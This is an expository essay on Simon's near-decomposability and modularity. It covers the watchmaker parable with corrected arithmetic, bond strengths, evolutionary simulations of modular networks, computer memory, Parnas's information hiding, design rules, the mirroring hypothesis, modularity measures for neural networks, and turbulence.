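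Yang then traced the effect of a 10 per cent rise in the price of agricultural products. Prices rose by an average of 4.47 per cent in the first-level subnetwork that contains agriculture and by 2.51 per cent in the second-level subnetwork around it. The effect became negligible at the fourth level, after reaching 18 industries. The calculation assumes the hierarchy and so leaves out weaker inputs at each stage. It therefore illustrates a use of the method but does not test whether the Guangdong economy is nearly decomposable.

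The method does not measure how nearly decomposable a network is. Yang says the boundaries are chosen by trial and error, guided by knowledge of the field and by whether the result is satisfactory. Successive boundaries in the Guangdong example differ by less than a factor of two, a much narrower separation than in Simon's building or in the strengths of chemical bonds. A small shift in a boundary could move an industry from one level to another.

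Two of the rules also depart from the aggregation theorem. The first joins two nodes if they share one strong link, so a long chain of strong links counts as a single subnetwork even if it settles slowly. The second sets the strength of a subnetwork's link to an outside node to the largest of its members' links to that node, whereas the theorem uses an average weighted by local equilibrium. In the four-state example, this second rule gives c for the coupling between blocks, twice the correct value of c/2. For two rings of 100 states joined by one door, it overstates the coupling a hundredfold.

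## Why weakly coupled parts might be common in nature

Simon held that nearly decomposable systems are rare among conceivable systems but common in nature. If so, something must favour them. Simon gave two explanations in his 1962 lecture, one about how complex things form and the other about how strong forces are used up within parts, leaving only weaker forces between them. Biologists have since explored whether natural selection also produces modules.

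### The two watchmakers

Simon told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and whenever he puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora makes sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger sub-assembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. Finished sub-assemblies hold together, so when Hora is interrupted he loses only the few pieces he has just put together, and he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

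Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent for each part added. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch and Tempus only one, but Hora finishes about nine in ten of the assemblies he starts, and Tempus finishes about 43 in a million. Simon also reckoned that an interruption costs Tempus 100 parts on average and costs Hora 5. He multiplied the three ratios:

(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99<sup>10</sup>/0.99<sup>1000</sup>) ≈ 3,800

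He rounded this to 4,000, so Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

That is about twice the correct figure. To find the correct one, let E<sub>n</sub> be the average number of steps it takes to put n parts together without an interruption. A watchmaker who has reached n − 1 parts needs one more step, and with probability p that step sends him back to the start. Therefore

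E<sub>n</sub> = E<sub>n−1</sub> + 1 + pE<sub>n</sub>

and, since E<sub>0</sub> = 0,

E<sub>n</sub> = ((1 − p)<sup>−n</sup> − 1)/p

With p = 0.01, Hora needs 10.57 steps per assembly, or about 1,170 per watch. Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch, just under 2,000 times as many. Simon's estimate of this ratio is higher because he assumed each of Hora's attempts takes 5 steps. That is roughly right for an interrupted attempt, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts finish all ten parts, so the average attempt takes 9.6 steps.

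The ratio also depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus ÷ Hora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,174 | 2,000 |
| 2% | 30 billion | 1,242 | 24 million |

If interruptions are rarer than about one in 5,000 steps, Tempus is faster, because Hora has 110 extra joins to make. Sub-assemblies help only when disturbances are frequent compared with the time it takes to build the whole.

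To apply the parable to evolution, Simon imagined parts drifting into a small volume and dispersing again unless they reach a stable arrangement in time. He didn't take the numerical estimate seriously, but he thought the model understated the advantage of hierarchy, because large unstable clusters are probably harder to complete than it assumes. He concluded that the time needed to evolve a complex form depends critically on the number and distribution of stable intermediate forms. He used this to explain why hierarchies are so common, writing that they are the complex forms "that have the time to evolve".

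### Stable parts and weak links

The parable is about whether parts hold together during construction, whereas near-decomposability is about how strongly they interact afterwards. The gears in Hora's finished watch mesh, so turning one immediately turns the others, including those from different sub-assemblies. Even if Hora soldered his last ten sub-assemblies together with joints stronger than any inside them, the calculation of his assembly time would be the same.

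Polymers are a real example of stable structures without weakly coupled parts. A nylon molecule is a long chain of identical units, and Simon noted that a chain of any length is relatively stable. By the reasoning of the parable, such chains should form easily, because an interruption destroys nothing. But the bond between two halves of the chain is as strong as the bonds within each half, so the chain has no natural blocks, like the insulated row of 100 cells. Simon counted it as a hierarchy with a span of one, the limiting case of his definition, but this doesn't make it nearly decomposable.

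Simon's example of Alexander's empire comes closer to supporting the argument. After Alexander died, the empire broke up into some of the major subsystems that had composed it. When a system breaks up into its original parts, the links between those parts were probably weaker than the links within them. But Simon called the comparison a fancy and left it to historians to judge.

The parable therefore needs the extra premise that links formed later are weaker than links formed earlier. Cooling makes this true in some physical systems. Only the strongest bonds survive in a hot gas. Weaker bonds can last only after it cools, so the larger structures that form later have weaker links between their parts.

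### Strong bonds that get used up

Simon's more direct reason for expecting weak links between units is that many strong bonds are exhaustible. An oxygen atom can form two covalent bonds. When two oxygen atoms join, each uses both of its bonds, so the molecule cannot form any more. Strongly bonded units therefore stop growing at a certain size, and only weaker forces act between them. In water, the hydrogen and oxygen atoms have no spare covalent bonds, but each molecule's charge is slightly uneven, so it can still weakly attract other molecules and dissolved salts.

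Covalent bonds are at least eight times as strong as hydrogen bonds, and this produces a far larger difference in how quickly they break. Ionic bonds generally lie between the two, and van der Waals forces, which attract all molecules to one another, are weaker still. At room temperature, the chance that random heat breaks a bond on any one occasion falls by a factor of e for roughly every additional 0.6 kilocalories per mole of bond energy. The chance is about 6 in 100 million for a bond of 10 kilocalories per mole and about 1 in 10<sup>58</sup> for a bond of 80. Molecules in warm water therefore change neighbours constantly, but random heat almost never separates the atoms within them.

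Simon also listed typical vibration frequencies as wave numbers, which are proportional to frequency. They reach about 1,000 per centimetre for molecular vibrations, start at about 10,000 for the electrons around a nucleus, and range from 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> for the surface of the nucleus. Smaller systems do vibrate faster, as he expected, but not always because of weak coupling. Electrons move faster than nuclei mainly because they are thousands of times lighter, and they interact strongly with the nuclei they hold together. Electrons are better described as fast variables that follow the slower nuclei than as a separate block.

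Exhaustion also depends on the kind of bond. A chain of carbon atoms with two side groups on each atom always has a free bond at each end, so it can grow indefinitely, and a diamond grows in a similar way in three dimensions. Electrical forces become negligible at large scales because positive and negative charges cancel. Gravity has no opposite charge to cancel it, so it dominates in astronomy even though it is much weaker. Planetary systems are still nearly independent of one another because they are far apart. A star like the Sun, placed as far away as the nearest star, would pull on the Earth about 70 billion times more weakly than the Sun does.

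Simon extended the argument to people, who can hold only one conversation at a time and be friends with only so many others. This limits the number of strong links per person, but it produces groups only if a person's friends are also friends with one another. The random networks with three links per node, which McDiarmid and Skerman discuss, have the same kind of limit but no slow patterns. The same objection applies to Simon's more general "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most others, because strong links can be rare without forming blocks. The exhaustion argument therefore works best in chemistry, where the atoms of a small molecule form their strong bonds with one another.

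### Goals that change one part at a time

Living things contain modules at many scales, from proteins to organs, and neither of Simon's arguments does much to explain why selection would keep them. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) review the proposed explanations in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*. They note that only a tiny fraction of possible solutions are modular, and these are often not the best, so a population that evolves towards a fixed goal is unlikely to find them.

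In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon suggested that modules evolve when the environment keeps changing and each new problem shares sub-problems with the last. They simulated the evolution of logic circuits and small neural networks, and measured modularity with the score Q, rescaled to account for the value expected in random networks. In one task, a network received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to report whether both sides contained an object. The networks did not become modular under this fixed goal. Kashtan and Alon then alternated the goal between "both sides" and "either side", which changed only how the network had to combine the two recognition results. Modular networks emerged, and evolution was faster. Goals that varied at random did not produce modules, and networks that started out modular soon lost their modules under a fixed goal.

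*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) replaced the simulations with a linear model in which an organism turns inputs into outputs through a matrix of links. The organism's fitness falls with the error in the outputs and, slightly, with the sum of the squared link strengths. Suppose one output should equal the first of two inputs. The network computes a × (first input) + b × (second input), where b is the strength of the link from the other block.

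If both inputs are always 1, any network with a + b = 1 is correct, and the lowest-cost solution is a = b = 0.5. If the inputs are always 1 and −1, any network with a − b = 1 is correct, and the lowest-cost solution is a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. Neither solution is modular. Only a = 1 and b = 0 is correct in both environments, so a population that switches rapidly between them evolves towards a network without the cross-link. When the switching stops, a lower-cost non-modular solution takes over again. The 2009 model also lost modularity once its goals stopped varying.

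The speed of environmental change matters because modularity has a long-term disadvantage. *Quasispecies Theory for Evolution of Modularity* (Park, Niestemski and Deem, 2012) assumes that modular systems adapt faster after a change but eventually reach a lower fitness because they have fewer possible designs. In its worked example, modularity emerges only if the environment changes at least once every 285 time steps, approximately.

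### The cost of connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, doubted that enough natural environments change in a modular way, or quickly enough, to explain the modules that biologists find. They tested a simpler cause, that connections are expensive to build and maintain. They evolved networks on the eight-pixel task for 25,000 generations with the goal fixed at "both sides". In half of the runs, selection rewarded performance alone. In the other half it also favoured networks with shorter connections, but this second criterion counted only a quarter of the time. They ran each version 50 times and report these medians and percentages:

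| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from extra runs, in which all the networks had first reached perfect performance on the original goal.

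A Q of 0.42 is weak evidence of modularity by itself, since random networks can score as high. The comparison with the control runs and the split between left and right inputs are better evidence that the networks divided the problem. Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect performance at every level of modularity, which explains why selection for performance alone did not favour modules. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, those with lower costs tended to be more modular.

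A connection cost also raised Q on a non-modular problem, detecting whether any four pixels were on, though less than on the original task. The effect also held when Clune and colleagues scrambled the positions of the inputs (Q = 0.35) and when they based the cost on the number of connections instead of their length. Adding varying goals raised modularity further. The cost alone raised it about as much as varying goals did at their best, and more than they did when goals changed slowly.

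Connection costs may not exist everywhere in nature. Clune and colleagues found the strongest evidence for them in blood vessels and nervous systems, where connections are physical objects. For gene networks, they offered only plausible mechanisms, such as the limited space near a gene for the proteins that regulate it.

Lowering connection costs does not necessarily make a network more modular. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), recurrent networks that evolved only to predict a chaotic system settled into a narrow range of intermediate modularity. Their connection costs then fell, but their modularity stayed in that range and did not increase.

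These simulations measured how the parts were linked but not how quickly they change, so they don't show whether the evolved modules would behave as Simon's theory predicts. One study in the review by Lorenz and colleagues comes closer to Simon's dynamics. It selected linear systems for stability, measured by the number of eigenvalues with a negative real part, and the systems developed a hierarchy of modules without any direct reward for it.

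### Later tests of evolved modularity

The simulations are sensitive to details that have little to do with the environment. In 2022, researchers whom Wentworth mentored tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's neural-network experiment with a simpler rule for choosing parents. Their networks were not modular under either fixed or varying goals. This was not an exact replication, but a general cause of modularity should not depend on how parents are chosen.

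Whether modularity evolves also depends on how mutations work. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random number to the strength of a link with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. With modular goals, only multiplication led to modular structure. Multiplication leaves a link of zero at zero and a weak link weak, so links that selection has removed tend to stay removed, whereas addition keeps restoring them. The paper describes multiplication as the better model of biological mutation, in which case the result would support the idea that modularity evolves in nature.

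*Why Don't the Modules Dominate?* (Qin, Gedeon and McKay, 2018) examines a model by Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner in which ten genes switch one another on and off. The genes must return to a target pattern after random disturbances. Later they must also maintain a second pattern, in which five genes keep their old settings and the other five reverse them. Modules can emerge in this model without repeated switching between goals, but the outcome depended on the search method. Copying the ten best networks unchanged into each new generation lowered the average Q, a measure of modularity, from 0.34 to 0.27.

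Modular networks also remained rare, and the fittest networks were often not modular. Qin and colleagues took 40 of these fit but non-modular networks and deleted every link between the two groups of genes, which made 24 of them fitter. The better modular designs were only a few mutations away, but the simulated evolution had not reached them. Qin and colleagues suspect that random variation in the fitness test kept evolution from reaching these designs, but they have no full explanation. A related model of hosts and parasites, in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, did not evolve greater modularity at any setting, even when only half of the genes had to respond to the changes.

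Evidence from real organisms is weaker than it once appeared. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, classified 117 bacterial species by how variable their habitats are, and found that species from variable habitats had significantly more modular metabolic networks. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* points out that modularity could be the cause rather than the effect, since bacteria with modular networks may be able to colonise more habitats.

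Takemoto and Borjigin (2011), in *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions*, found no such relationship in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, although archaea have a narrower range of habitats. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis with newer data and could not confirm the relationship. He attributed the earlier positive result mainly to missing metabolic reactions. This is plausible because a network with missing links can have a much higher Q than the complete one.

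### Altenberg's objection

The usual argument that modularity helps evolution is that a mutation in a modular organism changes one trait without disturbing the rest. Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, replied that the benefit depends on whether the directions in which mutations can change an organism line up with the directions in which selection rewards change, not on modularity itself. Modularity may make this alignment easier to achieve, but it is not sufficient.

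For example, suppose an animal's upper and lower jaws are both 10 millimetres long and would work best at 12. Suppose also that the loss of fitness is the square of the average shortfall plus four times the square of any difference in length between the jaws. The loss starts at 4. In a modular animal, a mutation that lengthens only the upper jaw by 1 millimetre raises the loss to 6.25, so selection removes it. If a single gene controls both jaws, a mutation that lengthens both by 1 millimetre reduces the loss to 1. The modular animal would have the advantage if selection favoured a longer upper jaw alone.

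Mathematical work on the "cost of complexity" supports Altenberg. In a standard model with a single smooth fitness peak, adaptation slows down at least in proportion to the number of traits. Lorenz and colleagues report that John Welch and David Waxman expected modularity to remove this slowdown and found that it didn't. Restricting each mutation to a few traits sped up adaptation if one trait was badly adapted, but could slow it down if all traits were equally far from their best values.

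The simulations with varying goals satisfy Altenberg's condition by design. The left and right halves of the eight-pixel task are separate problems, so a change to one module can improve one part of the answer. *Evolution of Modularity*, a post by Wentworth about Kashtan and Alon's work, concludes that modularity in a system evolves to match modularity in its environment. It contrasts this with the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins. The demands on a ribosome hardly vary, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. This explanation, if right, accounts for modular organisms only by assuming an environment whose parts already change separately. The connection-cost explanation avoids that assumption, but it applies only where links have a high cost.

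## Modules in software, firms and neural networks

Unlike evolution, engineers and managers plan where to divide a program, a product or a company. Many took Simon's advice on how to do it. They kept his idea of strong links inside each part and weak links between parts, but they often changed what counts as a link, and few kept the theorem about fast and slow behaviour.

### Memory hierarchies

Courtois kept the theorem and applied it to computer memory, which has several levels, ranging from small and fast to large and slow. A program can use data only from the fastest level. If the data is elsewhere, the computer must first fetch the page (a fixed-size unit of data) that contains it.

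The average time to access an item is the access time of the fastest memory plus, for each slower level, the chance of needing that level multiplied by the time to fetch a page from it. Suppose the fastest memory takes 1 microsecond and fetching a page from a drum, a rotating magnetic store, takes 10 milliseconds. If one access in 1,000 needs the drum, the average is 11 microseconds, and the program spends 91 per cent of its time waiting for the drum. If one access in 100,000 needs it, the average is 1.1 microseconds.

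Users and designers therefore have a strong reason to limit use of the slow levels. It also helps that a program tends to use only a small part of its data at any moment, and that this part changes slowly, so one fetched page usually serves many uses. Courtois concluded that most memory hierarchies are nearly completely decomposable, because each level is both much slower and much less often used than the one before it. If only the speeds differ greatly, the hierarchy still belongs to the wider class of systems with one-way links that Ando and Fisher studied.

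In his model, several programs share the memory, and the state of the system is the number of programs waiting at each level. All states with the same number of programs waiting for the slowest level form a block. Within a block, the other programs move quickly among the faster levels and reach a local equilibrium. Their average working speed at that equilibrium is enough to predict how the number waiting for the slowest level will change.

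The same method helped explain thrashing, a collapse in performance in which a computer spends most of its time moving pages. In Courtois's example, the main memory has room for 48 pages, and each program uses up to 20. Two programs fit completely, with 24 pages each, but eight programs get only six pages each and have to keep fetching pages they have lost. As each program's space shrinks, fetching becomes more frequent at an increasing rate.

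The drum in this example turns once every 20 milliseconds, while a program needs 1.39 seconds of processor time on average and a user takes 32 seconds to make a new request. The page traffic therefore settles long before the number of requests changes much. Courtois first calculated the processor's efficiency for each number of programs, then used the results to find whether a temporary rise in waiting requests would die away or reinforce itself. His analysis, published in Communications of the ACM (1975), includes a way to identify the critical loads that saturate a system.

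### Levels of abstraction

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra designed an operating system as a series of levels of abstraction, each of which hides some physical detail of the machine from the levels above. The lowest level shares out the processor, so programs above it can run as if each had its own. The next level hides the difference between main memory and drum storage. Software at one level can use only the simplifications made below it, so the designer has to decide which details to hide first.

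Courtois proposed two conditions for ordering levels of abstraction in software. An abstraction belongs at a low level if it makes the other levels easier to write, in which case programs will probably use it often. Software that controls a device also has to keep up with it, so any resource the software uses often should be at least as fast as the device. Both conditions put fast, frequently used resources at the bottom and slow, rarely used ones at the top, which is also the order that makes a memory hierarchy nearly decomposable. Courtois therefore conjectured that the criteria for aggregating resources often match those for ordering levels of abstraction. If they do, a designer can estimate the performance of the lower levels before the upper ones exist.

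The conjecture is plausible for software that manages hardware, because each device has a characteristic speed. It is less useful for software that hides a file format or a sorting method, neither of which has one.

### Information hiding

David Parnas, whom Courtois thanked along with Simon for discussing these ideas, proposed a criterion that does not depend on speed. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas 1972) compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line of text to the end of the line and lists all the resulting versions alphabetically. The line "weak links matter" would also appear as "links matter weak" and "matter weak links".

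The conventional design has a module for each step (input, shifting, alphabetising and output) and a master module that runs them in order. The modules share tables in memory, so the programmers of each one have to know how the tables are laid out. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a design decision from the others. For example, only the line-storage module contains the details of how the computer stores the text. Other modules get a character by calling it with the line, word and position.

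Parnas listed five decisions that were likely to change, and the table shows which modules programmers would have to revise in each design.

| Decision that changes | One module per step | One module per hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | All modules | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All modules | Line storage |
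| Indexing the shifted lines instead of storing them | Shifting, alphabetising, output | Shifting |
| Alphabetising the whole list at once | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

Simon draws boundaries by how strongly parts interact, while Parnas draws them by what the programmers of one part need to know about another, and these criteria can conflict. In Parnas's information-hiding design, almost every action of the program uses the line-storage module, so control passes between modules much more often than in the conventional design. Grouping the parts of the running program by interaction strength would probably put line storage in the same block as the modules that use it.

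Parnas recognised that this constant switching could make the program slow. He suggested that the assembler, the tool that produces the machine instructions, could insert a module's routines directly into the code that uses them. The boundaries between modules might then disappear from the final code. He also noted that the two designs could conceivably produce identical running programs. If they did, no measurement of the program could show which design its programmers used.

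Information hiding still fits Simon's picture if a link between two parts means that a change to one may require a change to the other. In the conventional design, a new way of packing characters affects every module, while in Parnas's design it affects only one. But the strength of a link depends on which changes people will want in future, which designers have to guess. Parnas specified the order in which the shifting module would list its lines, and later called this a design error because it needlessly ruled out other useful methods.

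Removing dependencies between modules does not always improve a program. Jackson (2026), in *Modularity in Software*, gives the example of a website where people comment on posts. Programmers can add intermediate modules so that the code for posts and the code for comments no longer depend directly on each other, but this may make the program much harder to read. Jackson prefers to give each function that users recognise, such as posting or commenting, its own module, and to coordinate the modules with short, separate rules. One rule deletes a post's comments when someone deletes the post. He also uses this structure to generate code, with a language model writing each module from its own specification. Counting dependencies would not show whether a module mixes several functions or whether one function is spread over several modules.

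### Design rules and the number of modules

The management researchers Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark drew on Simon, and their modules are much the same as his blocks. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006) lists three purposes of dividing a design into modules: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to allow for future uncertainty. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, from Baldwin and Clark's book *Design Rules*, also distinguishes hidden modules from visible ones. Decisions in a hidden module do not affect other modules. Visible modules contain the design rules that the designers of hidden modules must follow.

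For example, one company can design a lamp and another a toaster without consulting each other, as long as both follow the standard for wall sockets. Both designs depend strongly on that standard, since a new one would affect every appliance, but the designers can work independently because the standard rarely changes. Design rules are therefore more like slow variables that fast ones follow than like the poorly conducting walls between Simon's rooms.

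*Modularity, near-decomposability and interdependence* uses "modularity" for systems whose parts have almost no interdependence, and "near-decomposability" for systems in which some interdependence remains despite the designer's efforts to remove it.

Designers may not know about this remaining interdependence when they choose the modules. The engineers of Intel's Itanium chip divided its functions among separate teams and later found that a change to one module could disrupt the work of several hundred people. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, simulated what happens when designers choose too many or too few modules.

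Each simulated firm makes 30 decisions, each with two options. The firm's performance is the average of 30 contributions, one from each decision. Each contribution is a random number between 0 and 1 that changes whenever the firm reverses that decision or any decision it depends on. The decisions form five true modules of six, with many dependencies inside the modules and few between them, but the designers may divide the decisions into anything from one module to 30. In each period, each module's team picks one of its decisions at random and reverses it only if the module's own performance would improve.

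Ethiraj and Levinthal averaged the results over 100 runs. After 100 periods, firms with the correct five modules had an average performance of 0.680. Firms with one module reached 0.663, and firms with 30 modules fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Firms with three or six modules did about as well as those with five. Having a single module mainly slowed firms down, because they could attempt only one change per period. By period 1,000, the single-module firms had reached 0.685.

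Having too many modules did more lasting damage, because teams kept upsetting one another's work. Suppose decision A works best when it matches decision B, but B works best when the two differ. If a separate team controls each decision, the dissatisfied team reverses its decision, which makes the other team dissatisfied. After four changes both decisions are back where they started, and their combined performance never improves. A single team controlling both decisions stops because no single change would raise their combined performance.

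When firms could only copy modules from one another, having too many modules was better than having too few, because copying a large module replaces good decisions along with bad ones. When they could also make local changes, five modules again did best, at 0.718, and having too many was again worse than having too few. Each module above the correct number lowered performance by 0.0075 on average, and each missing module by 0.0059. The difference per module is small, but a designer can have up to 25 modules too many and at most four too few.

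The simulation keeps Simon's pattern of links but not his dynamics. Links between modules are few, but each is as strong as a link inside a module, because either kind can replace a decision's contribution with an unrelated random number. A module's effect on another module depends on the setting of one particular decision, not on a summary of the whole module, so the model has nothing like an aggregate variable.

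### Product structure and company structure

Engineers often record the dependencies among a product's components in a design structure matrix. It has a row and a column for each component and a mark wherever the component in the row depends on the one in the column. The matrix looks like Simon's table of heat flows, but a mark usually shows only that a dependency exists, not how strong it is.

*Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) uses such matrices to calculate a program's propagation cost, the average share of its files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of dependencies. Its example has six components. A depends on B and C, B on D, C on E, and E on F. If indirect dependencies are included and each component counts as depending on itself, A depends on six components, C on three, B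 and E on two each, and D and F on one each. The total is 15 out of a possible 36, so the propagation cost is 42 per cent.

This measure ignores the strength of links, which is central to Simon's theory. Suppose a program has two groups of ten files, and every file depends on all the others in its group and on none in the other group. Its propagation cost is 50 per cent. Making one file in the first group depend on one in the second raises the cost to 75 per cent, and adding a dependency in the opposite direction raises it to 100 per cent. If those two links are rarely used, the program would still have two blocks under Simon's analysis.

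MacCormack and colleagues used propagation cost to test the mirroring hypothesis, the idea that products tend to have the same structure as the organisations that make them. They compared open-source programs, written by large, scattered groups of volunteers, with similar programs from small, closely managed teams.

| Type of software | Open-source project | Closely managed team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 7.7% | 47.1% |
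| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

The open-source program had the lower propagation cost in every pair, by a factor of two to six. The open-source spreadsheet had the highest propagation cost of the open-source programs and the fewest credited contributors, 19 against 60 to 515 for the others. It had a higher density of direct dependencies than the program it was paired with but a lower propagation cost, so the arrangement of the dependencies mattered more than their number.

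The comparison does not show that the form of organisation caused the difference. MacCormack and colleagues included only large, successful open-source projects, and volunteers may have been able to make them succeed only because the programs were modular. The code for some commercial products was also unavailable, so the study used substitutes, such as the first public version of a program that a company had developed privately.

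In *The Mirroring Hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether ties between people, such as communication or a shared employer, match the technical dependencies between their tasks. If Bob's task depends on Alice's but Carol's task is separate from both, the hypothesis predicts a tie between Alice and Bob but not between either of them and Carol. Colfer and Baldwin explain the pattern as a way to save attention, because people make and keep contacts where their tasks cause problems for one another.

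Among the studies that described existing firms and industries, 70 per cent strongly supported the hypothesis, 22 per cent partly supported it and 8 per cent did not, but 56 per cent of the descriptive studies of open collaborative projects did not support it. Colfer and Baldwin suggest that digital tools let people coordinate interdependent work without the usual ties. This is compatible with MacCormack and colleagues' results, because an open-source program can be more modular than a commercial one and still contain many dependencies between the work of people who have no such ties.

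Colfer and Baldwin describe a "trap" in which a firm organised to match its current product is overtaken by outsiders who rearrange the parts. They recommend that firms in fast-changing industries know about more than the parts they make.

### Modules in neural networks

A neural network gets its structure through training, so researchers have to look for modules in the finished network. The researchers who tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's experiment were part of AI Safety Camp 2022. Their series of posts, *Selection Theorems*, is about how to measure modularity and what selects for it. They hoped a modular network would be easier to understand, because people could study its parts separately. They also wanted to know whether an AI system's goals would form a separate module, which might make those goals easier to inspect and change.

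Networks trained by modern methods apparently develop some modular structure without any deliberate pressure, whereas small networks evolved in simulations usually do not. The researchers considered several explanations, including that ordinary training has an effect similar to a connection cost. They also suggested that their repetition of Kashtan and Alon's experiment failed because switching repeatedly between the same two goals may favour a tangled network that suits that one switch. They proposed using many different goals built from the same sub-problems and never showing a network the same goal twice.

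To find modules, researchers usually turn the network into a graph and look for the division with the highest modularity score Q. They have to choose how to measure the strength of a link. Some use the sizes of the weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies signals passing from one unit to another. Others use the correlation between the activity of different units. The researchers at the camp did not think any of these choices was clearly right.

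A small example shows why weight sizes can mislead. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. One hidden unit computes the sum of the inputs and the other computes their difference. Each hidden unit sends its result to its own output if the result is positive, and sends zero otherwise. All six weights have size 1. If we put one input, one hidden unit and its output in each group, four of the six links are inside a group, and Q is 4/6 − 0.5, or about 0.17.

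Dividing the four weights that lead into the hidden units by 10 and multiplying the two that lead out by 10 does not change the network's output for any input. But the total size of the weights becomes 20.4, of which 20.2 is inside the groups, so Q rises to 0.49. This is almost the highest possible score for two groups, although each output still depends on both inputs as much as it did before. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the scale of each hidden unit before they measure Q.

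Even after the scale is fixed, two large weights between groups may cancel each other and have no combined effect. A small weight may have a large effect if the signal it carries varies a great deal. Measuring the information that two groups share has a different problem, because groups that do different jobs and never communicate can share a lot of information if they receive the same input.

Weak connections between groups of units do not by themselves show that the groups have separate functions. A better test is to disable a group and see which abilities the network loses. Weak connections and separate functions can occur together when a task divides cleanly into parts, as in some of the tiny networks that Clune and colleagues evolved.

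Ando and Simon's theorem also requires a system that runs long enough for its blocks to settle. Many neural networks pass each input through their layers only once, so they have no local equilibrium, and a cluster in their weights gives no reason to expect that one number can represent it. Recurrent networks feed their results back in as new input, so they do change over time, and researchers could in principle look for fast and slow patterns in them, as Courtois did in computer memory. The theorem applies to his work because he measured how often and how quickly the parts of a system interact. Information hiding, design structure matrices and clusters of weights use other kinds of link in place of those rates. They keep Simon's picture of strong links within blocks and weak links between them, but not the theorem's guarantee about long-run behaviour.

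## Systems that do not split into weakly coupled parts

Ando and Simon's theorem holds only while the links between blocks are weak. In the four-state example with c = 0.2, a system in A1 crosses to B1 with probability 0.2 per step and switches to A2 with probability 0.25, so leaving the block is almost as likely as moving within it. The eigenvalues are about 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0.23, with no clear gap between slow and fast patterns. The aggregate model predicts a slow eigenvalue of 0.8, which implies that an imbalance between the blocks halves in 3.1 steps, but it actually takes 5.0.

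The block total also becomes a poor summary. The table lists the probability of being in block A when the system starts in each of that block's two states, alongside the aggregate model's single prediction.

| Steps | Start in A1 | Start in A2 | Aggregate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

With c = 0.2, a start in A2 leaves about twice as much excess probability in block A after ten steps as a start in A1, and the ratio stays the same from then on. The starting state within the block therefore matters for as long as any imbalance between the blocks remains. With c = 0.002, block A's total probability after ten steps differs by only about 0.004 between the two starts.

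### Turbulence

In a turbulent flow, no wide gap separates fast motion from slow motion. In his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982), the physicist Kenneth Wilson described how the global circulation of air produces eddies thousands of miles wide, which break into smaller eddies, and so on down to millimetres, where viscosity damps the motion. In Andrei Kolmogorov's standard theory of turbulence, the time an eddy takes to turn over grows as the two-thirds power of its size, so an eddy ten times as large takes less than five times as long. Two eddies would have to differ about 350-fold in size to match the fiftyfold difference in speed in Simon's building. The flow contains eddies of every size in between, so any line between fast and slow would separate eddies that turn over at nearly the same rate.

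In the atmosphere, no length scale between about a millimetre and the size of atoms matters, which is why density, velocity and temperature are good summaries of the molecules. Even with those summaries, Wilson estimated that a simulation that included every eddy would need about 10<sup>25</sup> grid points.

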